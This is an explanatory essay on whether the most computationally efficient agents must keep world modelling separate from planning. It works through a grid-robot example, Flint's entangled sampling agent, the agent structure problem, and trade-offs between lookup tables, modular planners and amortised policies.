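# Do the most computationally efficient agents have to separate world modelling from planning?

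## The question and what its terms mean

Alex Flint asked in 2022 whether the most computationally efficient agents have to keep world modelling separate from planning, and nobody working on the theory of agents has since proved an answer either way. An agent in this literature, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot, is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions that tend to bring about some goal. Its *world model* is whatever in it represents the state of the world and how actions change that state. *Planning* means using a world model to work out which actions serve a goal, and the *planner* is the part of the agent that does this, if there is such a part.

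*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive, because it approximates what will happen if the agent takes a given action, and the planner normative, because it picks actions to achieve an objective. Engineers who keep the two separate can run several planners on one model, and when the agent fails, they can tell whether the cause was a wrong prediction or a bad search.

An agent doesn't need this layout, though. In a comment on John Wentworth's essay *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Flint sketched an agent that mixes modelling and planning so thoroughly that its memory never holds a world model. Mixing them generally takes extra computation. Flint added that it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of the agent must separate them again.

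A *module* is a part that affects the rest of the system only through a narrow, specifiable set of inputs and outputs. A *separated agent* has a world model and a planner that are distinct modules. An *entangled agent* acts just as well, but nobody can assign its modelling and its planning to distinct modules. Flint asks whether the most computationally efficient agent is always a separated one.

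### A robot in a grid of rooms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its choices by acting and receiving rewards. An example is a robot in a building of 100 rooms, laid out in a ten-by-ten grid. Some neighbouring rooms have a door between them and others have only a wall, but the robot can get from any room to any other. At each step it tries to move north, south, east or west, and if it meets a wall it stays where it is. One room holds a charger.

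A *policy* is the rule for choosing the robot's next action based on what it has observed and its goal, if it receives one. If the robot's only goal is to reach the charger, a list with one move for each room is a complete policy.

The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state x′, given the present state x and the action u. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it as p(x′ | x, u). Suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in ten. When it tries to go east through an open door, the transition function assigns 0.9 to the room on the other side and 0.1 to the room it is already in.

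The *value function* is the total future reward to be expected from a state, or from a state and an action. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) has the usual formula for the value of a state s under a policy π:

v_π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ], starting from s_0 = s

Here r is the reward at each step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the move into the charging room earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. If the wheels never slip and the robot always takes the shortest route, rooms with a door to the charging room have value 1, rooms two moves away have value 0.9, and rooms three moves away have value 0.81. A robot that stores a value for each room must also know where each door leads before it can use those values to choose a move, but a robot that stores a value for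 each pair of room and move doesn't need to know this, because it can take the move with the highest value.

The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* described two ways to get a policy from experience. An agent can learn a model and derive a controller from it, or learn a controller without learning a model. A model-free robot might store 400 numbers, one for each combination of room and move, but no record of which doors exist. After each move, it shifts the number for that room and move towards the reward it received plus 0.9 times the highest number for the room it has entered.

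*Model-free training* is reinforcement learning in which the designer supplies neither a world model nor a planning procedure. The term describes only the training, so a neural network trained this way may still form either one internally. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term slightly differently, counting an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full model would. The robot's 400 numbers qualify, since a transition function with an entry for every combination of room, move and next room has 40,000.

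### The agent structure problem

Flint was commenting on a broader question, the *agent structure problem*, which is whether systems that behave like agents must contain a world model and a planner. In an August 2019 post, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The post is listed in the *Agent-Structure Problem* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion has taken place. Garrabrant did not think the question was well specified, and saw part of the task as defining both terms so that the implication is true but not trivial. He also counted agent-like architecture in a program's history, so a giant lookup table that acts like an agent is not an immediate counterexample, because filling in the table may have required an agent-like search.

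Two systems can behave identically but have different structures. *Behavior versus structure*, a page from the research group Dovetail, gives the example of x + x and 2x, which return the same number for every x by different operations. Sorting algorithms likewise all put a list in the same order, but they differ greatly in how they do it. The distinction matters in practice for inputs that nobody has tried, because a system's structure determines what it will do with them, while a record of its past behaviour may not.

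Wentworth's September 2022 version starts from a formulation by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and a proof. The premise is that a system robustly pushes distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. The hoped-for conclusion is that the system contains a world model and a search process with high probability, approaching 1 as the system grows or undergoes more optimisation.

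Most of the essay explains what "contains" should mean. Wentworth's planner, the part that does the search, is anything that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. It need not try out possible actions one after another. His world model is a data structure that takes in observations and answers queries from the planner. He leaves the form of those queries open. The goal probably has to refer to things in the model, much as "reach the room with the charger" presupposes a map with rooms on it.

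Planner and world model must each sit behind a *Markov blanket*. In probability theory, a Markov blanket around something is a set of variables that screens it off from everything else: for anyone who knows the values in the blanket, further facts about the outside do not change the probabilities of what goes on inside. In symbols,

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

For the robot's planner, the blanket would consist of the goal, the queries and their answers, and the finished route. An observer who knows all of these would learn nothing more about the planner's workings from the building's temperature. Wentworth requires this screening only in a statistical sense, so a cosmic ray may flip a bit in the world model as long as such accidents carry practically no information in from outside.

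This is why he doesn't count results about behaviour alone. Coherence theorems, one of his examples, show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising a utility function, but not that anything inside the agent corresponds to that function. His other example is the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), known for the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025), the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. A fixed list of moves is also a deterministic policy, so the proof doesn't establish the slogan.

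Wentworth also requires more of a disproof than of a proof. Both have to replace the vague parts of the claim with precise definitions. A proof succeeds if its definitions plausibly fit the real world, because one good formalisation is enough to make the result useful. A disproof in one formalisation rules out only that formalisation, and someone may find a better one. His example is a critic who models agents and environments as arbitrary programs and appeals to Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs do. Real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. A convincing disproof would have to apply in every reasonable framework, as Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to every system of arithmetic that is expressive enough.

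The asymmetry is logically fair, but it makes the conjecture hard to refute. A reply in the discussion below the essay concedes that a physical counterexample might show that the problem description had missed something, rather than that the claim is basically false. Wentworth also rules out environments with no hidden state or too few states, so a theorem about the grid robot, which has only 100 possible rooms and always knows which one it is in, would not count.

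### Altair's formal sketch

In April 2024, Alex Altair described what a theorem might look like, in a post that Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* presents as the group's own version. On each turn, an environment sends an observation, a policy updates its internal state and returns an action, and the environment updates its own state in response. Altair takes a class of environments and a class of policies, and runs every policy in every environment. The environments have to be varied, because a simple trick can work throughout a narrow class. For example, if they were all mazes without loops, a policy could always get out by following the left-hand wall.

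Each policy π receives a score perf(π, t) for how well it has done across all the environments by time t. The next step throws out the policies that score too low or take too long to write down:

POL(t, r, n) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }

The threshold r is the required performance, and n is a cap on description length that excludes lookup tables. The *description length* of a behaviour is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces it, but Altair's cap applies to the policy as written. The cap must be loose enough to allow the ideal agent. Since no policy can score without limit in finite time, Altair then replaces r with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance.

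What remains is to say how agent-like the survivors are. Altair posits a function struct that assigns each policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1, and hopes for a bound of the form

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

for every policy that passes the filter. The bound is worthless if ε always equals 1. It becomes interesting if ε shrinks towards 0 as policies run for longer and come closer to the ideal, for then a developer who knew a system's size, running time and performance could calculate a minimum of agent structure without opening it up.

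Almost everything in the sketch is still unspecified. Altair did not fix the class of environments, the class of policies, the performance measure or how to measure a policy's length, and defined struct only by the range of its values. Altair therefore declined to call the sketch a conjecture, and Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". The lack of a full definition of struct is the most serious gap because the whole conclusion depends on it.

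Progress so far is modest. In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Winter Cross, a Dovetail fellow, models policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and lets the environment grow without end. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every policy that always repeats one action, its automaton must contain at least two distinct loops that lead to different actions. This is a conclusion about structure drawn from behaviour, assuming that policies are automata. Cross says it is a long way from agent structure.

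Even a complete theorem along Altair's lines might not answer Flint's question, because the sketch limits the length of a policy's program and Flint asked about computation. Dovetail's notion of agency is also looser than Wentworth's. The group's page *Agent* lists a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values and a mechanism for choosing actions, but allows that the world model may be mixed up with the planning. An agent that mixes the two could still have plenty of agent structure by that standard.

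### Three senses of separation

The claim that an agent "has a world model" has three versions that differ in strength, which the grid robot can illustrate. Suppose the robot now accepts any of the 100 rooms as its goal and always takes a shortest route.

The weakest claim is that information about the world can be recovered from the agent. Suppose the robot has no map, only a table with the best move for each combination of goal and present room. An outsider can still reconstruct the building by putting the robot in a room and naming the room to the east as its goal. The robot goes east if there is a door and sets off some other way if there is only a wall. The grid has 180 places where a door could be, so 180 such tests yield the complete floor plan. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes several earlier theorems as treating the agent as a mapping from tasks to policies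 and recovering the world model by querying that mapping at different inputs.

A stronger claim is that the agent stores a distinct representation of the world. A robot that keeps a list of the 180 possible doors, each marked open or closed, stores such a representation, unlike the robot with the table.

The strongest claim is that the representation and the planner are separate modules, which requires more than a stored map. For example, a robot might speed up its search by deleting from its map every door that leads away from the charger. It still has a map, but its goal has shaped the map in a way that a clean interface between model and planner would not allow. If the robot is then sent to the workshop, it may plan a long detour or find no route at all. A robot with separate modules would be *retargetable*, meaning it could pursue a different goal when only the goal input changes.

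Flint's question is about modules, so evidence for a weaker claim does not answer it. The field's vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) separates the question of whether a competent agent must carry certain distinctions in its memory (necessity) from whether an outsider can work them out from the agent's choices (recovery). One of the paper's results, called "informational modularity", is that when an agent's tests fall into separate blocks, its memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each block. This does not imply a boundary between a world model and a planner.

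### Four costs

An agent is efficient if it produces a given behaviour using few resources. As *Behavior versus structure* points out, infinitely many programs produce any computable behaviour, and these programs can differ in length and running time. Asking about the most efficient agent therefore means comparing all the programs that produce the same behaviour and examining the structure of the most efficient one. Which program that is depends on the measure used, and there are at least four candidates: the program's length, the computation it performs per decision, the memory it uses while running, and the data and computation used to train it.

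Two versions of the robot can use very different amounts of resources even though both accept any room as their goal and make identical moves. One has a map of 180 bits, one bit for each possible door, and a search procedure that plans afresh before every move. We assume that the procedure takes 2,000 bits to write down. The other has the table of best moves, which takes 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 bits at two bits a move.

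| Cost | Map and search | Table of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | about 2,200 bits | about 20,000 bits |
| Computation per decision | up to 400 checks for a door | one look-up |
| Memory while running | about 3,200 bits, with notes for the search | about 20,000 bits |
| Experience in training | test 180 possible doors | try 40,000 combinations of goal, room and move, if it learns each goal separately by trial and error |

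The separated robot needs a shorter program, less memory and less training data, but the table needs less computation per decision. The range of goals matters as much as the choice of which resource to minimise. A table for the charger alone takes only 200 bits, so it is also the shorter program and uses less memory. Each further goal adds 200 bits, and with these figures the map and search become the shorter program once there are eleven goals. The layout of the building matters too. If every possible door were open, the robot could choose its moves by comparing its row and column with the goal's, without a map or a search.

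Real algorithms also trade one resource for another. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* reports that the model-based approach can often learn from the smallest possible number of samples, but that it needs more memory and computation.

Training complicates the comparison further, because an agent can do a lot of computation once, during training, so that every later decision takes little. This is called *amortisation*. A designer who has the map can build the table without trial and error by running one search outwards from each of the 100 goals, which takes about 40,000 door checks in all, then writing down the best moves and throwing the map away. If the separated robot really makes 400 checks for each move, it will have made as many checks as it took to build the table after about 100 moves.

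Flint wrote of computational efficiency and conceded that mixing modelling with planning takes extra computation, so he probably did not mean program length or memory. He did not say whether computation in training counts, and the answer for the grid robot depends on that. The table uses less computation per decision, but if training counts, the map with its search uses less in total when the robot makes fewer than about 100 moves in its life.

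## An agent that plans without ever storing a world model

In the discussion under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Flint starts with a separated agent and turns it into an entangled one that should end up with the same plan. He assumes that the separated agent does both its modelling and its planning by some kind of gradient descent. This method improves a list of numbers by working out whether raising or lowering each one would help, then changing them all slightly in the directions that help. It is usually called gradient ascent when the aim is to raise a score rather than lower an error.

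The grid robot's plan therefore has to be a list of numbers, such as the probability of trying each direction in each room. The entangled robot starts with any plan, perhaps one that moves at random, and repeats a short loop:

1. It samples N candidate world models, each a complete guess at which doors exist.
2. It scores each candidate by how well it fits the robot's observations.
3. For each candidate, it works out which small change to the plan would get the robot to the charger sooner in that building. It makes the change in proportion to the candidate's score, so a poor fit hardly alters the plan.

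The robot then draws new candidates. At any moment its memory may hold a few guesses about the building, most of them wrong, but it never holds the robot's overall beliefs given everything it has observed. Flint thought someone with only the machine code might find it very difficult to tell the world model from the planning.

### Why the loop works

Let θ stand for the numbers that make up the plan and J(θ, m) for how well the plan would do if world model m were true. The agent draws models with probability q(m) and gives each a score w(m), which must not be negative. (If the modelling objective is an error, the agent has to convert it first, for example into e^(−error).) One pass through the loop changes the plan as follows:

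θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ w(m_i) ∇J(θ, m_i)

Here α is the step size, and ∇J is the gradient, the direction in which the plan improves fastest under that model. The change depends on which models the agent happens to draw, but its average does not:

E[ w(m) ∇J(θ, m) ] = Z · ∇F(θ)

F(θ) = Σ p(m) J(θ, m), with p(m) = q(m) w(m) / Z

F is the expected quality of the plan with each model weighted by p, the score-weighted distribution. Z is the average score and affects only the length of the step, so the loop is stochastic gradient ascent on F, and the agent never has to compute p. Each step is random but on average goes uphill. If q is the agent's beliefs before it saw the data, and w(m) is the probability of the data under m, then p is the distribution that Bayes' rule would give.

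Statisticians call the same weighting importance sampling, and use it to estimate averages over one distribution with samples from another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) points out that the estimate is right on average but may fluctuate widely.

### When it reaches the same plan

Flint wrote that the loop "should converge" to the separated agent's plan, citing general convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent. The usual proofs require F to be smooth and bounded, and the random steps to have the right average and limited variance. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, which lets the plan move as far as it needs to, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, which makes the noise die away. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

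Under these conditions, the slope of F at the current plan tends to zero. If F has a single peak, the plan approaches the best one. If F has many local optima (plans that no small change improves), the proofs don't establish which one the agent will reach.

Suppose a robot has to cross a hall with a pillar in the middle, and its plan is a list of points to pass through. Going left and going right of the pillar are both local optima, because no series of small improvements moves the path from one side to the other. If the first plan runs almost straight at the pillar, the first few gradient steps determine which side the path ends up on. The entangled robot's first steps depend on which models it samples, so it may go left where the separated robot, starting from the same plan, goes right. A separated robot that searched exhaustively would find the shorter way round, which gradient ascent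 might miss.

The two agents also have to plan for the same distribution over world models, so Flint compares his loop with an agent that computes the whole distribution and plans for it. Many separated agents keep only the most likely model. Suppose a robot gives a 60% chance to a door being open. The route through the door takes 2 moves if it is open and 20 if it is closed, while another route always takes 6. A robot that plans with the most likely model takes the door route. Flint's loop takes the other route, because the door route averages 9.2 moves.

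### Ten unknown doors

The difference in computation is easiest to see when both agents are sure to reach the same plan. Suppose the robot's building has 180 possible doors. The robot knows which of 170 exist but has never seen the other ten. Its log of earlier trips records only where each trip began and ended and how long it took, so the log constrains the ten doors jointly. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible floor plans, all equally likely beforehand, and exactly one fits the log, so that plan scores 1 and the rest score 0.

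If the entangled robot draws one floor plan at a time, it needs an average of about 1,024 draws for each useful step, because a floor plan that scores 0 leaves the route unchanged. If the route needs 100 useful steps, the robot scores about 102,400 floor plans. The separated robot scores each of the 1,024 floor plans at most once, keeps the one that fits, and then takes its 100 steps. Both robots take exactly the same 100 steps if they use the same starting route and step sizes, because only one floor plan ever changes the route.

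The robot saves about 101,000 scorings by storing the fitted model, which takes ten bits, one for each unknown door. Larger batches wouldn't help the entangled robot, because a batch of 1,024 contains on average one floor plan that fits, and about 37% of such batches contain none.

The figure of 1,024 agrees with a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis, who prove that, in a fairly general setting, accurate importance sampling needs about exp(D) samples. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the target distribution departs from the one that supplies the samples. In the example, D is the natural logarithm of 1,024, so exp(D) is 1,024. Each further yes/no unknown that the data settle doubles the number of samples needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the same threshold for estimating the probabilities of rare events. For this robot, a floor plan that fits the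 log is a rare event.

More informative data therefore make the entangled agent slower. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) lists less noise in the observations, more initial uncertainty and more dimensions as changes that drive the two distributions apart. With vague data the comparison can even reverse, if the separated agent insists on scoring every model:

| Floor plans that fit the log | Samples per useful step | Entangled robot, 100 useful steps | Separated robot that scores all |
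|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 32 | 3,200 | 1,024 |
| 512 | 2 | 200 | 1,024 |

The comparison in the last row is too favourable to the entangled robot. When many floor plans fit, each useful step follows only one of them, and 100 steps may be too few to average out the differences. The separated robot could also stop after about 40 scorings, when it would have about 20 fitting floor plans, then store those and plan for them as a group. They only approximate the full distribution, but the robot can reuse them at every step.

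### What the saving does not prove

The example supports the second of the three senses of separation, that an efficient agent stores a distinct representation of the world. The case would be stronger if the robot had to pursue several goals using the same floor plan. But the example compares only two programs, and Flint's question is about every program that does the same job. Answering it would require proving a lower bound, a minimum amount of computation that every entangled program needs.

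Theorists have proved lower bounds of this kind for memory. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) studies a learner that has to find a hidden string of n bits. Each example shows the learner a random n-bit string and whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. Raz proved that a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples. For a hidden string of 1,000 bits, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or 40 times the length of the string.

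This shows that storage can be necessary, but not what an agent must store or whether the store must be a module. Unlike Raz's learner, Flint's agent can also keep its observations and reread them for every candidate it scores. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes related bounds for learners that go through their examples a fixed number of times, whereas the entangled robot goes through its log about 102,400 times.

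A stored model can also depend on the agent's goal, and sometimes this improves the agent's decisions. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani argued this in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (2011). An agent that can compute its beliefs exactly loses nothing by doing so before it chooses an action, but if it can only approximate them, the best approximation may depend on the decision it has to make.

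Their example is a nuclear power plant whose operator doesn't know its temperature. Shutting the plant down has a moderate cost, but running it above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The operator's exact probability distribution over temperatures has two humps, a large one at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical point, but the operator has to approximate it with a single bell curve. One standard method fits the curve to the large hump and ignores the small one. Another matches the overall mean and spread but still underestimates the danger. Both lead to the wrong decision. A curve chosen for its effect on the decision describes the temperature imperfectly but leads the operator to decide correctly.

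Suppose a meltdown means a loss of 1,000 and a shutdown a loss of 10. The operator should then shut the plant down if the chance of overheating exceeds 1%. If the true chance is 3% but the fitted curve gives 0.1%, the operator keeps the plant running, with an expected loss of 30.

The algorithm that Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose alternates between adjusting the beliefs to suit the current decision and revising the decision to fit the new beliefs. In *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) extended the approach to decisions on a continuous scale and reported consistent improvements. They state that separating inference from decision-making is no longer optimal once the beliefs are approximate. An agent built this way stores a representation of the world, but the goal has shaped that representation, as it shaped the map from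 which the robot deleted doors.

People may save computation in a similar way when they make decisions. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* that people with little time to think should imagine extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, because those outcomes matter most to the choice. Their model can explain several known biases in memory and judgement.

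These results are the best evidence here against the claim that the most efficient agents must separate world modelling from planning, but they don't refute it. They compare how well agents decide when using approximations of a given form, whereas Flint asks how much computation agents need when they act equally well. A separated agent might match the calibrated one by using a richer approximation, and nobody has shown in general which of the two would need less computation.

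### A planner that samples models

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, built a planner that is close to Flint's loop and shows how much of the sampling an efficient agent can keep. It is designed for worlds whose transition function is unknown. On each run, it draws one transition function from the agent's current beliefs, simulates a single episode with it, and uses the outcome to update estimates of how good each action is. Each run reflects only part of the agent's beliefs, but the estimates average over many runs. Guez and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the action values of the best policy given the agent's initial beliefs.

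The agent saves computation partly by not updating its beliefs during a simulated run. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) reports that K simulated runs of length T need on the order of K samples and one belief update, whereas a planner that revises its beliefs at every imagined step needs T × K samples and many updates. The algorithm also creates only the parts of a sampled world that the run visits. On the Grid10 benchmark, with about a second to plan each step, it earned an average reward of 32.7, compared with 21.8 for the best competing algorithm.

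Unlike Flint's agent, this one draws its samples from beliefs that already take account of the data, so it doesn't waste 1,023 draws out of 1,024. Its planner and model can be separate modules even though the planner decides which parts of each sampled world are generated, because the planner only has to pass the model a state and an action and get back a next state. The saving here comes from modelling on demand, which a separated agent can also do.

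### More computation, yet equally good

Flint's descriptions of his construction seem to conflict. In 2022 he said the entangled agent generally requires more computation. In a 2025 reply in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, he said that for every separated agent there is an "equally-good" entangled one, and concluded that the best agents cannot be nicely separated.

The same reply resolves the conflict, because it claims only that the entangled agent arrives at the same plan in the limit of time. In the example with ten doors, the entangled agent needs about a hundred times as much computation to reach that plan. The conclusion is too strong even if computation doesn't count. An equally good entangled agent would show that the best agents need not be separated, but the separated ones would still be tied for best. The 2025 version also covers any separated agent, whereas the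 original claim covered only those that model and plan by gradient descent.

The reply was to a commenter called Q Home, who had asked how an agent could use world models without creating them. Q Home responded that the agent still has to do some modelling independently of planning to find the models that fit. Q Home added that the agent perhaps stores a pointer to the best models instead of the models themselves, and certainly stores its current plan separately from them.

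The routine that scores a floor plan against the log is modelling in the ordinary sense, and it doesn't need the robot's goal or current plan as input. In the loop as Flint wrote it, a programmer could put the sampling and scoring in one routine and the change to the plan in another, with only models and scores passing between them. The source code would then cleanly separate modelling from planning, even though the robot never stores a fitted model in memory.

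The best reply is that Flint denied only that the agent stores a model, and it doesn't store a pointer to one either. After each round the agent draws from the same distribution as before, and a model that scored well affects only the plan. The pointer that Q Home suspected would make the agent efficient, because it would store the floor plan that fitted in ten bits and the agent would no longer need to search for it. Flint suspected that he could entangle modelling and planning further, until it would be hard to say objectively that the algorithm forms a world model, but he didn't give such a version.

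### The robot factory

In the same discussion, Flint gives an example where a separate model and planner are a way to speed up a process that had neither. A computer builds robots and sends them out to collect a resource. Each robot follows a simple fixed policy, without a world model or planning. At the end of each day, the computer picks the robots that collected the most, and the next day it deploys more like them. Over time the robots improve, as animals do under natural selection. Flint finds it difficult to say where the world model and the planning are in this system. If they are anywhere, he says, they are spread across the computer, the robots and the world.

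This blind selection is slow, so Flint changes the design. The robots now send back video, which the computer uses to train a predictor of the outcome a robot policy would have. The computer then searches for policies with good predicted outcomes and deploys them. Flint considers the predictor a very clear world model and the search a very clear planning process, both added to make the process faster.

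The factory and the robot with ten unknown doors save different resources. Suppose the factory can deploy 100 robots a day. Blind selection then tries at most 100 policies a day, whereas the predictor might assess a million overnight. The design with the predictor may well do more computation, but it needs fewer days of trial and error, provided its predictions hold for policies unlike those already tried.

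The boundary between model and planner also depends on what the predictor outputs. If it predicts where the robots will go and what they will build, the computer can use it to search for policies that serve a new goal. But if it predicts only how much of the resource they will collect, the goal is built into the model, so a new goal requires a new predictor.

Flint did not conclude that efficiency always leads to this design. Engineers have settled on an explicit model with an explicit search over it, which he called a very clean architecture. But he suspected it is "just one architecture" for organising information in order to act, and he was not sure that all natural processes that do this would use it.

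## Lookup tables, short programs and small circuits

Each of Flint's factory robots follows a fixed policy without a world model or planning. The simplest such policy is a lookup table that lists an action for every history of observations the agent might have received. A large enough table can reproduce the behaviour of any deterministic agent for a limited time, so good behaviour alone can't prove that an agent has a world model or a planner. Arguments for separation therefore start from the table's size.

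Suppose the grid robot starts in an unfamiliar building and doesn't know which room it is in. At each step it senses which of the room's four sides have an open door, so there are 16 possible observations. After ten steps there are up to 16^10 possible histories, or about 1.1 trillion. A table that stores a two-bit move for each history takes about 2.2 trillion bits, and every further step multiplies that by 16. A program that draws a map as the robot moves and then searches the map stays the same length however long the robot runs, although it needs more memory as the map fills up.

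In 2025 Alfred Harwood worked out how far compression can help the table. Harwood imagines a sealed box that takes in strings and puts out other strings. The box may contain a program that computes some function, or it may contain a table. Harwood counts a program as a table if it stores a representation of every input and its output, even in compressed form. Suppose the table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and entry i occurs n_i times and has a code of l_i bits. The program can only tell where each code ends if the lengths satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1. The shortest table that satisfies it gives entry i a code of log₂(m/n_i) bits, so common entries get short codes. Its total length is

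L_min = Σ n_i log₂(m / n_i) = m · H

where H is the entropy of the entries, roughly the average number of bits it takes to specify one of them.

In one of Harwood's examples, the box holds a program of a million bits and seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs differ, the shortest table has m log₂ m bits, where m is the number of inputs and outputs combined. That passes a million bits when m is about 63,000, so an observer can rule out a table after about 31,500 correct answers. A program that actually adds the zeros stays the same length however many strings the observer tries. This difference is why Altair's sketch caps the length of a policy's program.

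The bound depends on Harwood's definition, because a table doesn't have to store its inputs. If the robot's table lists the moves for all 1.1 trillion histories in a fixed order, each move's position identifies its history, so two bits per entry are enough. By Harwood's formula, a table that also stores the histories needs about 44 bits per entry. But both tables grow in proportion to the number of histories, so the argument still holds with a smaller constant.

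A program can also be part table. To square the last digit of a number, a program can work out the digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood counts this as computing the function because the program never has to grow. The robot could similarly use its observations to work out which room it is in, then look up the move for that room. It would keep track of the world without planning, so an observer who has ruled out a pure table still can't conclude that the agent has a planner.

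### Fifty buildings and forty goals

The main argument for separation is about counting. An agent that has to pursue any of 40 goals in any of 50 environments could store 2,000 special policies, one for each combination. It could instead store 50 world models, 40 descriptions of goals and one planner that works with all of them. In general, with E environments and G goals, the two designs have lengths of about

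E × G × (length of a policy)

and

E × (length of a model) + G × (length of a goal) + (length of the planner)

For the grid robot, a policy for one goal in one building takes 200 bits, a map takes 180, and the search procedure takes 2,000. Seven bits are enough to name one of 100 rooms as the goal.

| Buildings | Goals | Special policies | Maps, goals and one planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 bits | 2,187 bits |
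| 50 | 1 | 10,000 bits | 11,007 bits |
| 1 | 40 | 8,000 bits | 2,460 bits |
| 50 | 40 | 400,000 bits | 11,280 bits |

With 50 buildings and 40 goals, the separated design is about 35 times shorter, mostly because there are many goals. With a single goal, the special policies are shorter even for 50 buildings, because a map of this building takes almost as many bits as a policy for it. The argument for separation is much stronger in worlds where a model takes far fewer bits than a policy.

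Wentworth added in August 2022 that training should produce a planner of this general kind. If a policy needs only a few of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value. More of the network's possible settings then implement that policy, so training is more likely to find one of them. Training on a wide variety of problems also requires the policy to be general. Wentworth expects a few general parts to meet both demands better than many special ones, provided the network can express them.

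Search has the further advantage that it can call itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco, Sacramento or Portland. Each is the same type of planning problem with a different goal, so one procedure that accepts any goal can handle them all. Even an agent with a single final goal therefore has a use for a retargetable planner. A proposal to change a trained system's goal relies on its planner being retargetable.

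A planner can also start by solving an easier version of the problem and use the solution as a guide. In a maze, it can ignore the walls to get the straight-line distance to the exit, then first explore the paths that reduce that distance. Wentworth observes that shortcuts like this depend heavily on the environment but rarely on the goal. For example, a robot with little time will benefit from checking its timetable first, whether it is going to the charger or the workshop.

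This observation also counts against separation. A planner can stay separate from the map if it works out its shortcuts from the map whenever it needs them. Storing the shortcuts saves computation, but then the planner itself contains facts about the building. If someone bricks up a corridor, the robot has to correct the planner as well as the map.

### From compact to modular

Flint's entangled agent is compact by the same test, because one copy of its sampling loop can serve all 50 buildings and all 40 goals, with a log of observations for each building. The counting argument rules out 2,000 special policies, but not one general program that never stores a fitted model.

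The shortest program may also contain a misleading map. With 40 goals, some doors may make no difference to any route the robot takes, whether the map marks them open or closed. The shortest program marks those doors in whatever way compresses best, so the map is partly wrong, and the set of goals determines where. If someone gives the robot a 41st goal, it may head for a closed door that the map marks as open.

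The text of a program also doesn't determine how the agent is structured when it runs. The robot's program of about 2,200 bits could start by computing the best move for every goal and room, store the results in a table of 20,000 bits and delete the map. The robot's memory would then contain only the table, even though the program's text includes a map and a planner.

A short program can also be extremely slow. The simplest planner tries every sequence of moves until one reaches the goal. It needs less code than a planner that searches outwards from the goal and notes which rooms it has already visited. If the shortest route has 18 moves, the first planner may have to try 4^18 sequences, about 69 billion, while the second makes at most 400 door checks. A few extra lines of code save almost all of the computation. Flint asked about computational efficiency, and the shortest program is often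 far from the most efficient.

### Paying for planning in advance

Trained agents can avoid searching altogether, and *Orthogonality is expensive* (Beren Millidge, 2023) explains why this is attractive. "Orthogonality" means that an agent can switch to an arbitrary goal while running. Agents that plan with a model are fully orthogonal, because an engineer can swap the world model, the planner or the reward function without changing the others. But planning afresh at every step takes an enormous amount of computation, whereas an agent with an amortised policy chooses each action with a single pass through a network.

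*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes the contrast more generally. A direct optimiser assesses particular courses of action and picks the best, while an amortised optimiser learns a mapping from inputs to solutions and uses rewards only to update it.

The agent loses flexibility in exchange. A policy learned under one reward function may do very badly under another. The agent's knowledge of the world can also transfer badly if reward shapes the whole network, as in the original work on deep Q-learning, which trained networks to estimate the value of each action. Such a network learns only what helps it earn that reward. A robot rewarded only for reaching the charger isn't trained to learn where the workshop is, and it can't recover that information if its goal changes. Millidge therefore treats full separation as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and computational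 efficiency, and places people and current deep-learning systems at various points along it.

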